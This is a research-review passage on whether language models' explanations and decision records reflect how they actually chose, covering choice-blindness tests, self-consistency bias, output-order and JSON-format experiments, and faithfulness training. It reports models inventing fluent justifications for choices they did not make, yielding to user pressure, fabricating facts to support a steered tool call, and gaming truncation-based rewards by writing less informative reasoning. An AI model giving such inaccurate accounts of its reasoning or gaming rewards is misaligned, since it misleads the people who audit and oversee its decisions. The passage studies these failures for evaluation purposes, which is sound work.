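A model can thus follow stable priorities and still describe them inaccurately, much as Rastogi's models rejected options for lacking facts that were in the options' profiles. The method can't show when the model made its choice, because the same attribute weights could fit a model that decides while reading the prompt and one that compares the attributes in writing. It also needs many comparable decisions. To use it on options the model writes itself, an experimenter would have to vary facts in the complaint, such as delivery times and costs, and then work out how each option rates on them.

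### Defending a choice the model did not make

Another way to test explanations is to ask people to explain a choice they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

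Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment for fifteen language models. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and explained why. With that answer still in the conversation, Wu sent one of three follow-up messages:

- In the misattribution condition, the message calmly stated that the model had preferred the reply it had actually rejected, and asked it to elaborate.
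- The control used the same wording but named the correct reply.
- In the pressure condition, the message named the correct reply, but added that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider.

Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen reply B, saying that it steered the conversation towards practical steps. When told that it had preferred A, it gave an equally fluent explanation, praising A for staying focused and criticising B for an unnecessary tangent.

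Pressure had a much larger effect. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models, after Wu excluded two because of a coding error. This result reflects compliance more than self-knowledge, since a model that changes its answer when a user asks it to reconsider may still be right about what it chose before.

The low acceptance rates under misattribution are also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the models could check the claim against their earlier answer. To test how much they relied on the written explanation in that answer, Wu had them first answer with only a label, such as "B". DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu highlights this increase in the summary, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Six rejected nearly all the false claims with or without the explanation, and one accepted fewer without it.

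The label was still there and contradicted the false claim, so the four models had the information they needed. A full explanation may make the contradiction easier to notice, or a model may defer more readily when it hasn't given reasons that it would have to take back. Wu concludes that some models only compare the claim with their earlier text, while others go back to the original replies. The experiment supports a difference between models, but it doesn't establish either mechanism or show what would happen if the earlier answer were missing altogether.

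Wu reports that models accepted false claims more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with a human annotator's, and a model can strongly prefer a reply that the annotator rejected. The probability the model gave to its choice would be a better measure of the preference's strength.

A convincing explanation of a refund in the parcel records is weak evidence of how the model chose it. Some models can explain a replacement just as convincingly if a user tells them that they chose one. Similarly, when Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model towards calling a tool, it invented facts to support the call. But a model's accepting a user's false claim about its choice doesn't show that its original explanation was false. DeepSeek-V3, for example, may really have chosen B because of the practical steps.

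### When an answer appears to be the model's own

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues mainly varied whether a model could see its earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer with the first one either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also described advice from another model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was hidden. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could set its advice and stated accuracy as they liked.

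The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first, averaged over the kinds of advice.

| Model and source given for the first answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, its own answer | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, another model's answer | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| o1-preview, its own answer | 42.6% | 18.1% |

With no advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. The published averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden answers, roughly the rate to expect from sampling and small differences between the prompts. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones.

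The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive to be consistent with one's own choices, because a model that tended to follow any visible answer should still have shown the effect. However, the new prompt also added a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might have made its answer less persuasive.

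The researchers also tested whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could always do correctly. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, it abandoned that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it did take the question into account. But about a quarter of the time, averaged over the kinds of advice, it kept a wrong answer that it had never given.

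Seeing its own answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer, computed from token probabilities, by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer contained no new evidence to justify the increase. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a similar effect in six open models. They placed an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer was in the model's turn, average confidence was 18 points higher as a percentage and 27 points higher on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

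Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with all four options for every question, including those the model would not have chosen. The model therefore became more confident in an answer that appeared where its own text normally goes, even if it hadn't produced that answer.

The 0.8 in the parcel record directly follows a choice in the model's own output, so the same bias could inflate it. Placing the finished record in a user's message and asking for the confidence again would measure that inflation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a written confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow the evidence and correctness more closely. A high number after "refund" may therefore reflect the model's commitment to a refund more than whether a refund is right.

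This bias could affect the choice itself if the model reasons before it fills in the record. Once the model proposes a refund in its reasoning, it may keep that answer even if the options it then lists favour a replacement. Asking the model to review its own record has the same problem, because the model can see the choice it already made.

### Asking the model when it decided

Asking the model whether it had settled on a refund before it listed the options would be more direct, but its answer would be poor evidence, for reasons Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user asks for the number several questions later, the model answers 7, so it seems to have kept 7 in mind.

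If we repeat the game with greedy decoding up to the final question and sample only the last reply, every run has the same text, and therefore the same internal state, until that reply. Yet one run may end in 7 and another in 3. This difference can't have existed before the reply, so neither run had its own secret number. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of inferring an earlier choice from a later report "deferred commitment", and applies the term to reports of reasons as well as choices.

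Greedy decoding throughout would make the model give the same number every time, but this wouldn't show that it had chosen the number at the start. The final question adds text that the network processes before answering. A question about the parcel record would also add text, and the record would already contain four options and a refund. The model could infer a plausible history of the choice from these, just as a reader could.

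The model may still have favoured 7 from the beginning, just as it may have favoured a refund before it wrote the list. To find out, an experimenter has to measure the preference at that earlier point, for example by making the model choose early.

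## Output order and training in small decision models

A model can't reliably report when it made a choice, but an experimenter can control when it has to state one by changing the format of the reply. For the parcel complaint, three prompts could ask for the same decision:

- the choice alone
- the choice, then the list of options
- the list of options, then the choice

When a model states its choice before listing the options, the list can't affect the choice. Any differences between these choices and the ones it makes when asked for a choice alone must come from random sampling or the wording of the request, so the number of differences serves as a baseline. If putting the list first changes more choices than this, writing the list probably changed some of them. The changes may be for the worse, though, and the model may not have compared the options to make them.

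### Explaining before or after the choice

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, ran this experiment with short explanations in place of lists. Three models each played the role of an American with a given political party who either rented or owned a home, and answered a survey about affordable housing. They chose from supplied answers about how much they supported a development near or far from that home and how they would vote on it. For each model, the researchers compared 360 choices in each explanation format with direct choices on the same questions.

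| Model | Agreement with direct choice, choice first | Agreement with direct choice, explanation first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 17.0 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 33.9 points |

Explaining first clearly changed many of Gemma's choices. The effect on Phi-4 is much less certain, because about a fifth of its choices differed even when the explanation came after the choice. This baseline is also imperfect, since each session contained several questions and an explanation of one answer could have influenced the next choice.

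When the models explained first, Qwen's support for the housing fell by an average of 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and Gemma's fell by 0.36. Phi-4's answers shifted in both directions about equally. Since these are opinions, the experiment can't show whether the changes were improvements.

Qwen and Phi-4 also mentioned distance over 30 percentage points more often when they explained before choosing. This focus on distance may have lowered Qwen's support, but Cai and colleagues didn't test whether the content of the explanations caused the new choices.

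### Text that steers decisions without improving them

Driving decisions have correct answers. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model with a 7-billion-parameter language component chose a direction of travel from camera images. The researchers trained versions of it to explain before deciding, decide before explaining, or do either on request. They scored the decisions by F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly given commands and has a maximum of 100%.

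| Training | Order when tested | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | Decision only | 73.49% |
| Explanation first | Explanation first | 72.14% |
| Decision first | Decision first | 74.50% |
| Half of each | Explanation first | 71.71% |
| Half of each | Decision first | 74.04% |

Replacing the explanation-first model's reasoning with an unrelated text lowered F1 from 72.14% to 11.84%. Reversing only the directions in its own reasoning lowered F1 to 16.80%. An editing test would therefore classify this reasoning as essential, but it didn't improve decisions on average, since the version trained without any explanations made slightly better ones.

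The model trained with half its examples in each order gives the fairest comparison, because its weights were the same in both tests. Deciding first raised its F1 by 2.3 points. When the researchers changed only the requested order for two general video models, deciding first raised accuracy by 1.1 to 4.1 points on three benchmarks.

Writing the reasoning first sometimes helps. An earlier, weaker version of the driving model improved from 63.73% to 68.89% with reasoning, and more concise, better organised reasoning brought the stronger model to 73.85%. In a robot-handling task, reasoning first raised the success rate from 62.0% to 67.1%, but deciding first raised it to 69.2%.

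The decision-first models also did better than models trained without explanations, even though an explanation written after a decision can't affect it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training, because learning to explain may improve how the network represents the scene. A shop might also benefit from training a model on good lists of options, even if the model never wrote a list before choosing.

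These results may not carry over to complaints. A driving model receives the road scene as visual input, and putting it into words may lose information. A complaint is already text, and the right remedy may depend on facts that the model has to work out in writing, such as whether a deadline has passed.

### The cost of filling in fields

A decision record also has to follow a format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve 100 competition mathematics problems in free prose, in prose covering a set of required topics, or in JSON, which puts each item in a labelled field. The JSON fields covered the same required topics, so comparing JSON with the second kind of prose isolates the effect of the format.

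| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

The last column comes from separate runs, but it suggests that the weaker models could solve many of these problems if they reasoned before filling in the fields. Fan attributes the drop in accuracy to formatting competing with reasoning for a limited capacity. But Haiku's accuracy dropped mainly because about half of its JSON replies reached the length limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped, so some other effect of the format must explain its drop in accuracy.

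Sonnet's apparent immunity is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the full JSON condition, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan blames a change in the company's servers, but outsiders can't check this.

Leaving out the reasoning fields was even worse for GPT-4o, which solved 17.0% of the problems when the JSON had room only for an answer and 58.7% when it had one field for reasoning. The effect of JSON also depended on the subject. In single runs of 100 multiple-choice questions each, JSON raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law but lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one helped with law, whereas physics required a continuous derivation. Of these results, the one for law comes closest to showing a benefit from a decision record, though the questions supplied the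 options.

Fan recommends having the model reason first and format its answer later. This may well improve the choices, but it makes the record weaker evidence of how the model made them. If the model settles on a refund in its free reasoning, this order means it lists the options after choosing, so an auditor would need to keep the reasoning as well.

### What training on records rewards

A company could train a small model to write decision records by giving it thousands of examples. In ordinary supervised training, the model learns to make each token of the example more probable. With k for the written confidence, the loss for one record is

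−log P(L | x) − log P(c | x, L) − log P(k | x, L, c).

The three terms reward the model for producing a plausible list, the recorded choice and the recorded confidence, but none rewards it for basing the choice on the list. If every complaint with photos in the training records ends in a refund, a model that learns to give a refund whenever there are photos will predict all of those choices, whatever its list contains.

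Training favors using the list if the list helps predict the choice in ways that the complaint doesn't. But if the people who wrote the records usually put their preferred option first, the model can learn to choose the first option without comparing it with the others, and that may be the simplest way to use the list.

Most of the weight in training also goes to the wording of the list. If the list has 60 tokens and the choice has one, a loss averaged over tokens gives the choice less than 2% of the weight. Another problem is that the confidence term rewards numbers that resemble those in the records. If the recorded confidence is 0.8 for decisions that are right 60% of the time, the model will learn to write 0.8 for them.

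The model also learns to base each choice on the list in the training example, but in use it has to write the list itself. If its own lists are worse than those in the examples, it may have learned to rely on them more than it should. This could be one reason why the explanation-first driving model did worse than the one that decided first.

### Choosing without writing a list

GLiDE, the decision model that returns a probability for each supplied option without writing any text, shows what such training has to improve on. Its loss contains nothing about the wording of a list:

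−0.3 × log p(y | x) + 0.7 × D(q ‖ p).

Here y is the correct option, p is GLiDE's distribution over the options, and q is a target distribution from one or more teacher models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. A target such as 0.70 for refund, 0.05 for replace, 0.25 for escalate and 0 for asking for details teaches the model that refund is best and that escalation is a reasonable alternative.

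One teacher reasons in text during training. If it assigns an option a probability of at least 80% before reasoning, Allahyar and colleagues use those initial probabilities. Otherwise, they average its probabilities from before and after reasoning. GLiDE learns from the results of written reasoning without producing any itself, much as the decision-first driving model may have benefited from its explanations.

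Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, answers are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers are averaged, weighted by group size. The 27-billion-parameter GLiDE V1.2 had an error of 2.0% on a public leaderboard's private questions. The model took about a tenth of a second per decision.

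| Confidence threshold | Decisions passed to a person | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81.5% |
| 0.7 | 23.9% | 92.0% |
| 0.8 | 32.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.9 | 44.0% | 97.4% |

The table implies that, with a threshold of 0.8, the model would have got right only about 53% of the decisions it passed on, so its confidence separates easy cases from hard ones fairly well. However, calibration varied by task and model size. The calibration error was 1.8% on language tasks but 7.5% on knowledge questions, and GLiDE versions with 2 billion parameters or fewer had overall errors of 4.9% to 7.6%.

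These figures come from the developer's paper, although the leaderboard's maintainers scored the answers. They don't measure how well GLiDE would handle customer complaints. The comparison is still useful because a model that writes a list takes longer, and the extra time should bring a benefit, such as more accurate choices or better decisions about which cases to pass on.

GLiDE can't invent options, so comparing it directly with a model that writes its own would be unfair to that model. An experimenter could instead copy the option names from the finished list, without the comments, and give them to GLiDE along with the complaint. If GLiDE chose as well from the names alone, the list would have been useful for supplying the options, but GLiDE would not have needed the comments on their merits. If it chose worse, the comments might have helped, or the other model might be better at choosing.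 Running the same model with and without the comments would separate these explanations.

### Training a model to depend on its text

Some researchers have added the missing incentive. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, then let the model write the rest again. The score for step i is

s_i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾),

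where q is the question, r is the original reasoning, r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning with the replaced step and its new continuation, and a is the original answer. A score of 2 means that the replacement made the original answer about seven times less probable.

They keep the altered texts that score between 0.5 and 8 and train the model on what follows the replaced step, giving more weight to texts with higher scores. They also add the correct answer to some of these texts to preserve accuracy. The average score rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that Qwen3 models hardly used the text on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With this training, Qwen3-4B's score on StrategyQA rose from 0.03 to 0.58.

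Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but their own table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 50% to 41% on grade-school word problems, with error ranges that don't overlap. The goal is also a problem, because a model gets a low score if it identifies a fact as irrelevant and returns to its original answer, which is often the right thing to do. For example, a shop would want the model to ignore a comment about football beside the replace option.

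In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first would answer if the question were changed. In one version, the original question includes a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. If the second model predicts correctly, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it predicts incorrectly, the first model tries to rewrite its reasoning so that the second model can predict correctly.

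With r⁺ and y⁺ for a faithful text and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ for an unfaithful pair, the loss is

−R × log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)).

R weights each example according to whether the reasoning helped or misled the second model. The published formula also adds a tiny constant inside the second logarithm to keep it finite. On questions with hints, training added 35 points to a score that combines detecting influence with avoiding false alarms. On more general changes to the question, predictions improved by only 2 points. The gains didn't extend to hints against an answer.

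This training makes the text a better description of the model's behaviour, but the choice need not depend on the text. Hase and Potts note that a trained model may still defer to the professor, as long as its reasoning shows this. In the parcel example, a model could choose a refund because the customer threatened a bad review, then write a list that includes that reason. The list would be post-hoc but faithful, which may be enough for an auditor.

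### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

One way to make a model's choice depend on its written reasoning is to reward the model whenever cutting that reasoning short changes its answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B in *CRoS*, using two rewards based on truncation, one of them the early answering test. The model learned to write less, averaging 350 and 316 tokens of reasoning under these rewards, compared with 1,890 when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

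The shorter texts were also less informative. Only 27% and 30% of them explicitly derived the final answer. Yu and colleagues argue that the model exploited the loss of content that truncation causes. If a text contains little useful information, the answer is close to a guess, so it changes easily wherever the text is cut. Accuracy on new types of puzzle was 34.2% under both rewards, down from 37.0% before training.

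Rewarding the model for changing its answer after an inserted mistake had a similar side effect. The share of texts in which the model corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%, presumably because correcting mistakes reduces its reward.

CRoS avoids removing or falsifying anything by shuffling the lines of the reasoning. Its score is

F = ℓ(original text) − (the average of ℓ over shuffled texts),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer. The score is high when the answer becomes less likely after shuffling. Among several correct replies to the same question, those with higher scores earn a larger reward, and wrong replies earn nothing for dependence.

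On the new types of puzzle, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% before training. A frozen copy of the untrained model computes the scores, so a high F shows that the untrained model's answer depends on the order of the text, but it is less direct evidence about how the trained model uses the text.

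CRoS also seems unsuited to lists of options. Order should matter in a calculation, where a later step often needs an earlier one, but a model that compares four options on their merits should make the same choice whatever their order. That model's F would be near zero, and a model that favoured whichever option came first could get a higher reward. A better reward for lists would be based on changing a relevant fact beside an option and checking whether the choice responds correctly, as Somov and colleagues did with edited checklists. Their training worked well for grading but poorly for fact-checking.

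After CRoS training, the model also gave in to misleading hints more often, at a rate of 0.218 compared with 0.106 before. On three tests containing questions with no good answer, it was less likely to decline to answer, and on one of these the rate of declining fell from 0.113 to 0.040. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model may produce an answer in its reasoning when it should decline, and then carry that answer into the reply. A shop that wants its model to pass difficult complaints to a person would need to check for this problem.

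### Confidence and the decision to defer

A shop can pass a complaint to a person in two ways. The model can choose "escalate", or the shop can hand over any complaint where the model's confidence is below a threshold, which Allahyar and colleagues call deferral. The shop can set the threshold by comparing costs.

Suppose an unjustified refund costs the shop $40 and wrongly refusing one costs $10. If the model returns a probability that a refund is justified, the shop should pay when that probability is at least

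40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.8.

If the model writes 0.8 but refunds are justified in only 60% of such cases, paying costs an average of 0.4 × $40 = $16 per complaint, while refusing costs 0.6 × $10 = $6. The rule is sound, but following it here loses an extra $10 per complaint on average because the model's estimate is too high.

A long list of options doesn't make the model's confidence score more trustworthy. A model that settled on a refund before writing can still list four sensible options with several advantages for each. A person who sees the list may mistake it for a careful comparison and approve the refund too quickly. The only way to find out whether a score of 0.8 means the model is right 80% of the time is to collect decisions with that score and count how many were right.

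The format experiments can also be adapted to test whether the list improves deferral. The experimenter would need complaints for which experts have agreed on the right remedy. The model would handle each complaint twice, once giving only a choice and a confidence, and once writing the list first. The experimenter should then compare accuracy with the same number of cases deferred in each format. Otherwise, a list that raised every confidence would make the model act on more cases, and the accuracies would not be comparable.

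Suppose there are 1,000 complaints, and the 300 least confident decisions in each format go to a person. If 91% of the remaining 700 decisions are right without a list and 92% are right with one, the list adds seven correct decisions. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. A rise to 96% would be hard to attribute to chance and might justify the extra time.

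The list could improve the model's confidence estimate even if it has no effect on the choice. A model about to choose a refund might write that a replacement "keeps the sale", and that line could lead it to report a confidence of 0.6 instead of 0.8. To test this, the experimenter can fix the choice in advance and ask for the confidence with and without the list. The useful measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that a correct choice receives a higher confidence than a wrong one. If the list raises confidence equally for right and wrong choices, the AUC will stay the same.

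Another control would insert a list of the same length from a different complaint. If this list raised the confidence as much as the model's own list, the model would be responding to the presence of a list rather than to what it had written about the case.
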